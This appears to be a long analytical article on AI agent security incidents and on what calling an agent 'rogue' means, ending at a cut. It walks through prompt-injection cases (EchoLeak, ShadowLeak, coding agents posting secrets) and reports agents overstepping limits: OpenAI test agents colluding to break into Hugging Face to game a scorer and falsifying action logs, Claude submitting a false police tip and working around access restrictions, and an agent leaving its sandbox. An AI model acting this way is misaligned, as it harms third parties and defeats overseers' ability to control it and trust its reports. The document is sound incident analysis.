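### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing a user. The outsider had no access to Copilot or to the emails and files it could read on the user's behalf.

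When the user later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the outsider's email along with the company's own documents and follow the instructions in it. The answer would send confidential details to an outside server as soon as it appeared on the user's screen. Aim called this a "zero-click" flaw because the user did not have to click on anything. In Reddy and Gujral's account, the user still had to be using Copilot, but Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning the user's email in the background.

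Aim calls this kind of flaw an "LLM scope violation", which can mislead readers who know the word "scope" from OAuth. Copilot read only what the user could read, so it didn't exceed its scope in the OAuth sense. The fault was that a stranger also got to read the answer. A read-only limit like the one in the invoice example would not have helped, because Copilot didn't need to change a file or send an email.

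Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair on its own servers that month. Aim published the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss said Microsoft took a very long time to fix such a flaw, partly because it had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

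In EchoLeak, Aim demonstrated a working attack on a product that thousands of companies used, but nobody has reported a victim. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI system in commercial use, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes that a dozen products had already shown the same general weakness. Unlike the usual form of the attack, EchoLeak did not require the user to click a link.

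A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the data left from the AI service's servers, so the user's company might find no trace in its browser or network records. An investigator would need the provider's logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims in this case either.

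### Coding agents that posted secrets

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published similar findings about three coding agents, based on work with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

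All three can run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts a program on a temporary machine when something happens in a repository, such as a new pull request. The agent reads titles, descriptions and comments, some of which strangers may have written. The machine holds keys and tokens for the job. The agent can run commands on that machine and publish text on GitHub.

The researchers planted instructions in the text and obtained keys or tokens from all three agents. Anthropic's and Google's agents posted the keys or tokens in comments on the project's pages. Keeping credentials away from the model, as Kasselman and colleagues require, helps little if the model can run commands on the machine that holds them.

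Not every project was exposed. According to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs started by a pull request from someone else's copy of a repository. Most agent integrations that need secrets use a different setting that supplies them. Copilot also started work only after a person assigned it the issue, but the planted text was invisible on the page that person would have read.

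The vendors confirmed the findings and responded differently:

| Vendor | Reward | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and updated its documentation | The agent still had more tools than a review needs |
| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions for the model | The agent had the same tools |
| GitHub | $500 | First said it could not reproduce the flaw, later called it a known architectural limitation | No change reported |

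Google's fix gives the model more text to weigh against the outsider's text, so the fix still relies on the judgment that failed. Anthropic's fix closed one route, but on 29 April 2026 Microsoft reported another to Anthropic, in the related Claude Code GitHub Action. The action kept secrets from the commands the agent ran, but not from the agent's file-reading tool. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on 5 May. The gap is similar to that in an approval gate that covers only one way of deleting email.

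The Next Web reported that none of the three vendors had published a security advisory or listed the flaws in the public catalogue that security scanners use, so companies running an older version could miss the problem. Neither The Next Web nor SecurityWeek names a company that lost secrets through these agents, but outsiders have been trying to steal secrets this way. Microsoft began its research after it observed planted instructions in public repositories that used agents from several vendors.

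### Taking away one part of the combination

Willison attributes these leaks to a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. Microsoft has a similar rule that an automated agent should never be able to do all three of these things: read untrusted input, reach sensitive systems or secrets, and change something or communicate externally. Microsoft's third item is broader than Willison's because an outsider who can't get data out may still want the agent to delete or alter it.

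The rule suits a code-reviewing agent well, because the agent has to read strangers' text and post a comment but doesn't need tools that can reach secrets. Other jobs need all three abilities. An agent that answers customers' emails must read what customers write, look up their records and send a reply. The company then has to restrict each part, for instance by letting the agent open only the record of the customer who wrote and reply only to that customer's address.

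Hardy's capabilities take this approach further. Surapani and colleagues argue that a program which can use only the references somebody has given it can't become a confused deputy, though none of the agent frameworks they reviewed applied this rule throughout. For agents, "can't" is probably too strong. The compiler's code fixed which capability it would use for each purpose, while a model chooses based on the text it reads. An agent authorized to pay suppliers could still pay the wrong one because of a sentence planted in that text. Limiting the agent to a list of known suppliers would reduce the damage, and a person could approve the larger payments.

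### When no outsider gave the instruction

A program is a confused deputy when a request or text from someone who has no right to take an action leads the program to take it. The published accounts of Meta's forum post, Amazon's Cost Explorer outage and the PixelLeak screenshots mention no such person. Calling these incidents confused deputy cases stretches the term to cover almost any agent that does something its owner didn't want.

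It would also suggest the wrong remedy. If no one planted an instruction, even a perfect filter for planted instructions would not have prevented Meta's forum post. A read-only token would have prevented it whether it originated with an outsider or the model.

Siu and colleagues use a separate term, task drift, for an agent that expands its own task. Their example is a cooking assistant that is supposed to order ingredients but also adds a new skillet to the shopping cart because the recipe recommends a particular pan. They classify this as drift because no outside source commanded the purchase, although the recipe influenced it. If the recipe's author had written "add this pan to your cart", the same purchase would be an injection. The classification depends on whether the model was following an instruction or responding to information, and Siu and colleagues acknowledge that there may be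 no perfect method for establishing which text led to an action.

Investigators of a real incident therefore need at least a record of everything the agent read. Nobody has published one for Meta's agent or for Kiro, so although no outside instruction has been reported in either case, the public evidence doesn't rule one out.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft

A thief can also abuse an AI product's access without using its AI. Companies put Drift, a chatbot owned by the sales software firm Salesloft, on their websites. They connected it to services such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections.

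Intruders entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client notice from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

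Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft's first notice, on 20 August, urged customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which invalidated the old tokens, but did not say that anyone had stolen them. Google's security researchers first described the theft as affecting Salesforce connections. On 28 August, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) widened the warning in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* to every token stored in Drift or connected to it.

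The stolen data could contain more credentials. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company among the victims, searched the data stolen from it and found 104 of its own tokens. It saw no suspicious activity involving them and replaced them all.

The thieves sent the requests themselves, and no language model chose any of these actions. Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were valid, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's platform. A more cautious chatbot would have made no difference, but tokens with a narrower scope could have limited what the thieves copied.

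An investigator would need evidence beyond the token, such as the network address the requests came from, to tell a thief's requests from Drift's own. A stolen token and a misled agent also need different repairs. Cancelling the stolen tokens shut the thieves out, but cancelling Copilot's access would have stopped EchoLeak only until Microsoft restored it, because the next planted email could have tricked Copilot into misusing the new credential in the same way.

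## What it means to call an agent rogue

People who call an agent rogue blame the agent itself rather than whoever set its permissions or an outsider who misled it. But journalists, security engineers and AI safety researchers use the word for different things, so "the agent went rogue" can be true in one sense and false in another.

### Three uses of the word

In the news, a rogue agent is usually one that did something nobody wanted. The Verge used the word for the reply that Meta's agent posted on a forum. TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* uses it for a made-up message that a model sent to the police through a web form. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* refers to "rogue models" at OpenAI that hacked another company. Readers can learn from the word that something went wrong, but not how serious it was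 or why it happened.

Security lists use the word for an agent whose behaviour departs from its assigned purpose, whatever the cause.

AI safety researchers usually use "rogue" more narrowly, for an agent that knowingly pursues an aim against the wishes of the people overseeing it. Researchers at Anthropic call this agentic misalignment, in which a model "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions". Their examples include protecting another model and steering a human coworker.

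If a stranger's email tricks an agent into sending out customer data, a news report might call the agent rogue. The agent would probably also count as rogue on a security list, because it no longer serves its purpose. It isn't rogue in the AI safety sense, though, if it treated the stranger's text as a legitimate instruction.

### Two entries on OWASP's list

The security sense of "rogue" comes from the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used guides to software security. According to Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, more than a hundred people worked on the list, and OWASP published it on 9 December 2025.

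"Rogue Agents" is the tenth entry in OWASP's top 10 for agentic AI. The security company Aikido summarizes it as compromised or misaligned agents that do harm "while appearing legitimate". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes them as "compromised or malicious agents" and likens them to insider threats. "Malicious" implies intent, while a misaligned agent may only be following its purpose badly. Both summaries include agents that an outsider has taken over.

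Aikido's examples are just as mixed. One agent keeps sending out data after a single planted instruction, another silently approves unsafe actions, and a third, meant to cut costs, deletes backups. The third agent may simply have counted the backups as waste. It makes sense for a security team to group these cases, because its first steps are the same in each and it can investigate why the agent acted later. Aikido lists sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), monitoring and a kill switch.

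Microsoft summarizes the third entry on the list, "Identity and Privilege Abuse", as the exploitation of delegated trust, inherited credentials or chains of roles. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* gives typical patterns, such as a powerful agent giving a helper all of its own access, or a later session misusing a credential that an agent stored. PointGuard AI attributes the problem to agents lacking their own identity and argues that this makes true least privilege impossible. The second claim goes too far, because a company can issue an agent a read-only token in the user's name.

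One incident can belong under both entries. The cost-cutting agent had to have permission to delete backups and also had to choose to delete them. Amazon's Cost Explorer outage fits the privilege entry well because, according to employees, Kiro had an engineer's full permissions. It fits the rogue entry only if deleting a live environment departed from Kiro's purpose. It may not have, since engineers sometimes fix faults that way.

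Astrix's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped* counts three of the list's first four risks as matters of identity, tools and delegated trust. One of those three, tampering with plugins and other components, is only loosely related to identity. Still, the list covers how agents get and use access far more than it covers agents that turn against their owners.

### What the strong claim requires

In the strict sense, a rogue agent knowingly crosses a limit set for it. Four things must be true, and each needs its own evidence:

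1. Somebody had set a limit. A dated instruction, policy or setting from before the incident would show this.
2. The agent had been told of the limit or could infer it. Investigators need the exact text the model received just before it acted.
3. The agent crossed the limit. The record of its tool calls should show this, and investigators can check that record against the logs of the system it reached.
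4. The crossing was neither an error nor another party's instruction. The best evidence is the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, everything it had read, and repeated runs of the same situation.

In this test, "knowingly" can mean that information about the limit appeared in the model's reasoning or measurably changed what it did. Applying the test therefore doesn't require a view on whether a model has a mind.

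The first condition can fail because of wording. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second sentence describes the environment, so if it is false, the model has no instruction to stay offline.

The hardest part of the second condition is judging whether the agent could have inferred the limit, because almost any limit looks obvious after an accident. A fair standard is whether a competent person who had only the agent's text would have recognized it. A page that demands payment meets this standard, since its owner plainly doesn't want people to read it for free. A tool that fails to open certain pages may not, because the failure could come from a rule or a defect.

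Repeated runs help test the fourth condition. Suppose a model attacks an outside website in 40 of 100 runs when its instructions describe everything as simulated. If the number falls to 2 when the instructions make clear that the website is real, the model's false belief that the website was simulated explains most of the attacks. If it falls only to 38, the belief hardly mattered. Such runs show how a model tends to behave in a situation, but they can't prove what happened in the original run.

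METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published its own list of what investigators should establish. The list includes which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether the agent tried to deceive people, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Hardly any company has published this much detail about an incident in its ordinary business.

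None of the following incidents meets all four conditions on the published facts:

| Incident | Limit | Agent had the limit | Crossed it | Error or outside instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum post | None published | Unknown | Unknown | No reasoning published |
| Yue's inbox | Wait for consent | Perhaps not, after compaction | Yes | The lost instruction may explain the first deletions |
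| PixelLeak | None reported | The private setting was a hint | Arguable | The agents apparently overlooked outside readers |
| PocketOS | No destructive git commands unless asked | Probably | In spirit | The agent later wrote that it had guessed |

### Why an apology is weak evidence

A language model's confession carries less weight than a person's because the model does not remember the act or have a person's usual reason to deny it. When a user asks why it deleted a database, the model writes a reply from the text of the conversation, which now includes the accusation. If the software has discarded the model's earlier reasoning, the model has to reconstruct a reason from the remaining text.

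Developers train models to be agreeable, and admitting fault has no consequences for the model, so it would probably apologize whether an incident came from defiance, a bad guess or a bug in the surrounding software. An apology is therefore nearly useless for telling these causes apart, and so is a denial.

An apology can still give investigators a lead, as at PocketOS, where Crane matched the rule the agent quoted to its documented instructions.

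Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is much better evidence, because at that point nobody has accused it of anything. But a model can leave out what influenced it, and its training can make this worse. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained models on their written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. The company tries to avoid this because such training may teach a model to hide its actual reasons.

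### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

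On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which models write programs that exploit known security flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some were accidentally given impossible tasks. Agents looking for a way to cheat discovered each other and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

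The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve. Stealing the answers mattered less, because many of the agents could already produce the expected answer but believed the scorer would also check how they had got it.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realized the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway. The agents thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and they generally tended to help their "peers". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around 11 July quickly took part.

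This is the best documented case for calling agents rogue in the strict sense. OpenAI had set limits, the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that they were exceeding them, and Hugging Face confirmed the break-in. The agents wrongly assumed that the scorer checked their methods. This mistake affected why they wanted to get in, but it did not lead them to think that anyone had allowed it.

The condition about another party's instruction is harder to apply, because the agents gave each other orders. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had taken on work that came from that agent. Agents acting as recruiters sometimes put heavy pressure on others. But an instruction excuses an agent only if the agent believes it came from someone entitled to give it. These agents treated the orders as coming from other agents and recognized that the work was out of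 scope.

Calling the agents rogue in the strict sense doesn't require them to have had aims of their own. An employee who falsifies accounts to meet a sales target has crossed a limit even though the company set the target. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), published before the investigation, describes the models in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as focused on their assigned tests rather than independent goals. The test did reward a passing score, but some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group, which is hard to explain if they were only trying to complete their assignments.

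The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents' stated purpose was always to fool the scorer, not people, and they showed little interest in altering their written reasoning. That makes the reasoning more believable than the record of actions, but investigators still can't rely on a log the agent can change.

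The investigators had better access than outsiders usually get. They worked at OpenAI for six days, unpaid by the company, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but the investigators state that, apart from what they flag, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, still called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. Another commenter quotes a case in which one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, which suggests that the limit was recognizable from inside the test.

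Nobody had given the agents access to Hugging Face's internal systems, so the break-in was not a delegated-permission failure. Narrowing an employee's role or adding a scope to a token would not have addressed it. OpenAI needed stronger isolation, better monitoring and models that stop when a task turns out to be impossible.

### Working around a restriction instead of stopping

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed similar but less dramatic behaviour. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for retrieving web pages. In most of the cases, Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

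The categories differ in how clearly anyone had set a limit. A fee or a token requirement shows that the owner wants to restrict access, and an agent hardly needs to be told not to run commands on a stranger's server. A limit in Claude's own retrieval tool is more ambiguous, since a person who can't open a document in one program will often try another without thinking of it as disobedience.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers the cases much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September. But the severity of an incident doesn't show whether the agent acted knowingly, since an agent can knowingly get past a fee and harm almost nobody, or delete a company's database by mistake. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't tell in how many cases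 the agent acted knowingly.

The best-known example is a false tip submitted through a police form. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned on 18 July to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description.

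Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms in general. Claude therefore crossed no explicit limit unless a false tip counts as destructive, which is a reasonable reading. A competent person would also have inferred that inventing evidence in a murder case was not allowed.

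The available evidence doesn't show whether the model made a mistake. It may have treated the form as another practice exercise without registering that police officers might read the result. If its reasoning before the submission mentioned real police, the case for calling it "rogue" would be strong, but without access to that reasoning, the question remains open. According to TechRadar's headline, the police called the "rogue behavior" unacceptable. In Bot Mutiny's account, they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, which is a complaint about Anthropic.

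### Models that testers had told nothing was real

A case is harder to judge when the agent has false information about its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four occurred in security tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

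On those facts alone, the models made an honest mistake. But they later came across evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have interpreted this evidence in a way that let them keep believing in the simulation, which it calls motivated reasoning. It also calls the models reckless for being willing to take harmful actions on the real internet to solve a test. It accepts that the test set-up contributed, and mentions that one fictional target shared its name with a real website.

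A model that avoids checking something because the answer would be inconvenient fits the strict sense of "rogue" only in part, because, like a person who does this, it is neither simply mistaken nor fully informed. Axios reports that one model recognized that it had reached an account unrelated to the exercise and stopped its attack. At least one model could therefore draw the right conclusion, but this doesn't prove that the others did so and carried on. As of late August, Anthropic was still rerunning the models with changes to the environment and inspecting their internal states to find out whether they had.

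To look for further cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. It found no other incident of similar or greater severity, but this result depends on Claude's ability to recognize misconduct by other Claude models. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents.

### WorkOS and the researcher's agent

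WorkOS sells login and access software to other companies. On 30 October 2026, its staff noticed an unusually high number of requests to its customer records and traced them to an internal sales tool. The company disclosed the incident on 2 November. Two days later, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) listed it among several hacks.

The explanation changed in WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), dated 6 November, which attributed the requests to a security researcher's agent that had left its isolated test environment. The researcher had come forward and confirmed deleting the data and sharing it with nobody. The data included business contacts, account histories and excerpts from sales calls and support discussions.

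An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's technical evidence to WorkOS's logs. The match is good evidence of where the requests came from, but much weaker evidence that the agent escaped, because WorkOS's logs don't record what happened inside the researcher's test environment. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) therefore attributes the claim of an escape to the researcher, who has an obvious interest in the incident being seen as an accident.

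"Escaped" could also mean either that the agent broke through a barrier or that the barrier had a gap, as in Anthropic's tests. WorkOS's account doesn't include the agent's instructions or its reasoning. The agent was running ARTEX, a framework for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. ARTEX may have worked as designed but on the wrong target. It is also popular with criminals (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*), so its use alone is little evidence of who was behind an attack.

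WorkOS lists four faults of its own. The tool was open to the internet, it accepted a weak credential, nothing limited the rate of requests, and the monitoring raised no alarm for five days. The company concludes that with proper controls the incident "would have been mitigated or prevented entirely".

If the researcher's account is right, the agent was rogue by the standard of OWASP's entry, because it left its assigned purpose. The claim that it was rogue in the strict sense is unproven. The incident also wasn't a failure of delegated permissions, since WorkOS had never given the agent access. The faults WorkOS found would have been just as serious if a thief had sent the requests.

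### Bad permissions and bad behaviour together

An incident can involve both bad permissions and bad behaviour by the agent, as the Amazon outage showed. The WorkOS incident also depended on the agent sending the requests and the tool accepting them, so blaming one doesn't excuse the other.

Anthropic takes this view of its own incidents. Its August account describes a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in involved a similar mix of failures. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left part of its set-up open to anyone on the internet, and that the agents used it in the attack.

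A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helps to separate the effect of a model's behavior from the effect of its access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while the model worked on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people or organizations. It did not do so in the other 34, so internet access alone can't account for the harm. But without that access, none of the nine runs could have affected anyone outside the test.

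Access matters most for how much a fault costs. If agents carry out n tasks, cross a limit in a share p of them, and do an average amount of harm h each time, the expected harm is

n × p × h

If a company gives agents 10,000 tasks and they cross a limit in one of every 1,000, it can expect ten crossings. These may do almost no harm if the agents can only read one forum thread. If the agents hold an engineer's full role, any one crossing could shut down a service. Better behaviour makes crossings less frequent, while narrower access reduces the harm each one can do.

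An agent can be rogue in the strict sense and still be partly the product of its developer's mistakes. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. Anthropic doesn't regard such flaws as the only cause of misbehaviour.

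Narrower permissions help less when an agent looks for access nobody gave it. In one of Anthropic's July cases, according to Axios, a model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned roughly 9,000 others before it compromised one company's application. That company had a weakness to fix, but a search that large is likely to find a vulnerable system somewhere. The developer can limit what its own agents may reach but can't repair every weak system on the internet, so it has to rely more on isolation and on the model stopping when it hasn't been given access.

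## How news reports and incident counts describe these events

Five of ten headlines about the Meta incident contain the word "rogue", and only one mentions the person who acted on the agent's advice. The ten include one each from The Information, The Verge, The Decoder, Engadget and ITPro. The other five are Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, Landes's *Meta’s AI Agent Triggers Security Breach in Hours-Long Incident*, Techzine's *AI agent error leads to data breach at Meta* and Knowles's *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (2026).

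| Account | Subject of the headline | Verb | "Rogue"? | Person who acted on the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | A rogue AI agent | Triggers | Yes | No |
| The Verge | A rogue AI | Led to | Yes | No |
| The Decoder | A rogue AI agent | Caused | Yes | No |
| Slashdot | Rogue AI | Triggers | Yes | No |
| Landymore | Rogue AI agent | Triggers | Yes | No |
| Engadget | A Meta agentic AI | Sparked | No | No |
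| Landes | Meta's AI agent | Triggers | No | No |
| Techzine | AI agent error | Leads to | No | No |
| Knowles | Meta AI agent | Exposes | No | No |
| ITPro | Meta engineer | Trusted, ended up exposing | No | Yes |

These ten are not a random sample, and Slashdot's headline is a reworded version of The Verge's.

Most of the verbs in the headlines are defensible, because an agent can trigger an incident even if a person takes a step in between. "Exposes" omits that step, but Knowles writes in the first sentence of the article that the agent's faulty guidance led an engineer to expose the data. The Decoder also mentions the second employee in its text. People who saw only the headlines would think an AI had exposed the data itself.

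ITPro's headline has the opposite gap. It omits the fact that the agent published its advice without approval, so the story could just as well be about an employee who believed a chatbot. A headline with both facts, such as "Meta employee followed wrong advice that an AI agent posted without approval", would have been one word shorter than ITPro's.

Headlines about Amazon's Cost Explorer outage also tend to put the AI first. The Financial Times article is called *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, although the outage affected one cost-tracking tool in one region. The Decoder's headline used the verb "decided" for Kiro's deletion of the environment. Gizmodo's made Amazon the subject but referred to an "AI-Caused Outage", though Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. None of the three headlines mentions the engineer's unexpectedly broad permissions.

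Corvin's and Markovic's headlines about PixelLeak both make AI agents the subject and give the full number of screenshots, so they attribute every image to an agent. Glow's figures don't establish this, because developers could use gitshot themselves. The headlines also leave out the developers who had asked for the pictures.

None of these Amazon and PixelLeak headlines use the word "rogue." If journalists reserved it for the most drastic acts, they would be more likely to apply it to Kiro's deletion of a live environment than to a forum reply.

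### Details that changed in the retelling

Claims about the agent's credentials in the Meta incident became more definite with each retelling. In the first reports, the agent posted a reply. Meta has never disclosed which account or credential it used. The technology news site VentureBeat then inferred from "the available evidence" that the agent had held valid credentials, while noting that nobody had publicly explained the incident at a forensic level. Later in the article, it states without qualification that the agent "held valid credentials the entire time". Intelligibberish's *Meta's Rogue AI Agent Granted Engineers Access to Systems They Shouldn't See* (2026) cites VentureBeat for the claim that the agent used the credentials of the engineer who had invoked it, but VentureBeat did not specify whose credentials they were.

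It is reasonable to guess that the agent used valid credentials, because the forum accepted the post. That doesn't show whose credentials they were, which affects whether Meta's logs could distinguish the agent's posts from the engineer's.

Tech Jack Solutions' *A Rogue AI Agent Triggered a Sev 1 Security Incident at Meta* similarly reports that the agent posted "as the engineer", and attributes the incident to the agent's ability to impersonate a user. This could be true, since a bot footer can appear under a person's name, but none of the first reports support it.

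The same article says the person who asked the question believed a human colleague had answered, which contradicts Meta's statement to The Verge that the employee knew a bot had written the answer. Meta benefits from its own version, but nobody has published evidence against it. Tech Jack Solutions also calls Sev 1 the highest severity level, but it is Meta's second-highest.

ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script* leaves out the employee who followed the advice. It says the post had "content that inadvertently opened access" to the data, and that engineers who came across the post could see more than they should. This contradicts the first reports, in which the post contained only advice and the exposure began after an employee acted on it. A company that relied on ComplexDiscovery's version might scan forum posts for secrets and never ask how one employee's action could open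 so much data to colleagues.

ComplexDiscovery also treats the engineer who asked the question and the person who ran the agent as the same person. Landes leaves out the person who ran the agent and says it "spotted a forum post and took initiative", as if it had been watching the forum on its own. Landes also attributes the exposure to configuration changes, which is plausible, but the first reports don't describe what the employee did.

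Knowles changes the story in the other direction by tracing the leak to a routine query to an internal agent, which proposed the harmful steps. That explanation leaves out the unapproved post, so it describes a person who trusted a wrong answer and gives no sign that the agent did anything it hadn't been asked to do.

A longer chain of sources does not always mean more errors. Techzine worked from a report by the news site Trending Topics, which had relied on The Information, yet it kept both employees and the order of events. It made one small change by saying that the engineer wanted help formulating a response, while The Information reported a request to analyse the question. This change makes the agent seem to have strayed less from its task, because a person who asks for help with a response probably intends to post one.

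Accounts of Amazon's incidents changed in similar ways as they were retold. The Financial Times's sources said that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment Cost Explorer ran on. Landymore described this as the deletion of "the entire coding environment", which sounds like the environment programmers write code in. Landymore also wrote that Amazon's leaders had admitted in a March meeting that AI-assisted changes were disrupting the retail business. But the Financial Times, as cited by Ars Technica, reported that the reference to AI was in a briefing note and was removed before the meeting.

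News reports also use the same label for separate events. Slashdot introduced the forum incident as the second time in a month that an agent "went rogue at Meta". The first was the deletion of Summer Yue's email, which involved a personal inbox and an open-source agent, not a Meta system. In August, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) covered another incident under a headline in which Meta admits that "its agents have gone rogue". Someone who searches for Meta and rogue agents will find all three and may take them for one story.

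### Why the accounts differ

The best documented cause is that journalists had incomplete material from the start. The Information worked from internal messages and an incident report that Meta has not published, and Meta has answered few technical questions. Meta could correct, in one sentence, the claim that the agent posted as the engineer. Without more answers, writers who want to explain the incident have to guess, and VentureBeat's article makes a guess and then states it as fact within a single page.

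Several retellings also rested on other retellings. ComplexDiscovery's list of news sources includes TechCrunch and VentureBeat but neither The Information nor The Verge.

The paywall may have contributed to the mistake. Non-subscribers can read only the opening of The Information's article, which says an agent's unapproved action led to the exposure but stops before anyone acts on the advice. A writer who had read only that opening could easily conclude that the post itself exposed the data. This explanation is conjecture, since other outlets soon reported that someone had acted on the advice.

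The role of AI writing tools is also unclear. ComplexDiscovery discloses that generative AI assisted with its article, and Gadget Review, which published Landes's account, uses AI to refine its editorial process. A summarizing tool could have merged the two engineers into one, but people make that mistake too.

The need to keep headlines short explains some omissions, since the article often mentions the employee the headline leaves out. But it can't explain all of them, because the alternative headline above includes both the employee and the unapproved post and is only one word longer than The Decoder's.

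The commercial interests are easy to document, but it is harder to show how they affected any particular sentence. VentureBeat's article maps the incident to security products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and Cisco. The guess that the agent had valid credentials helps make the case for products that monitor what an agent does after it logs in, but that doesn't prove that any vendor shaped the guess. Meta and Amazon have an interest in attributing incidents to human error, because both companies want customers and employees to use agents.

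AI companies may also gain from alarming stories. Landymore raises the possibility that Meta might play up the incident to advertise how capable its AI is becoming, but doesn't claim to know. AI safety campaigners gain attention when the public hears that an agent went "rogue", though none of these accounts shows a campaigner introducing the word. The Information had already used it in its headline and first sentence, so later outlets could repeat it without any motive of their own.

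### How wording affects blame

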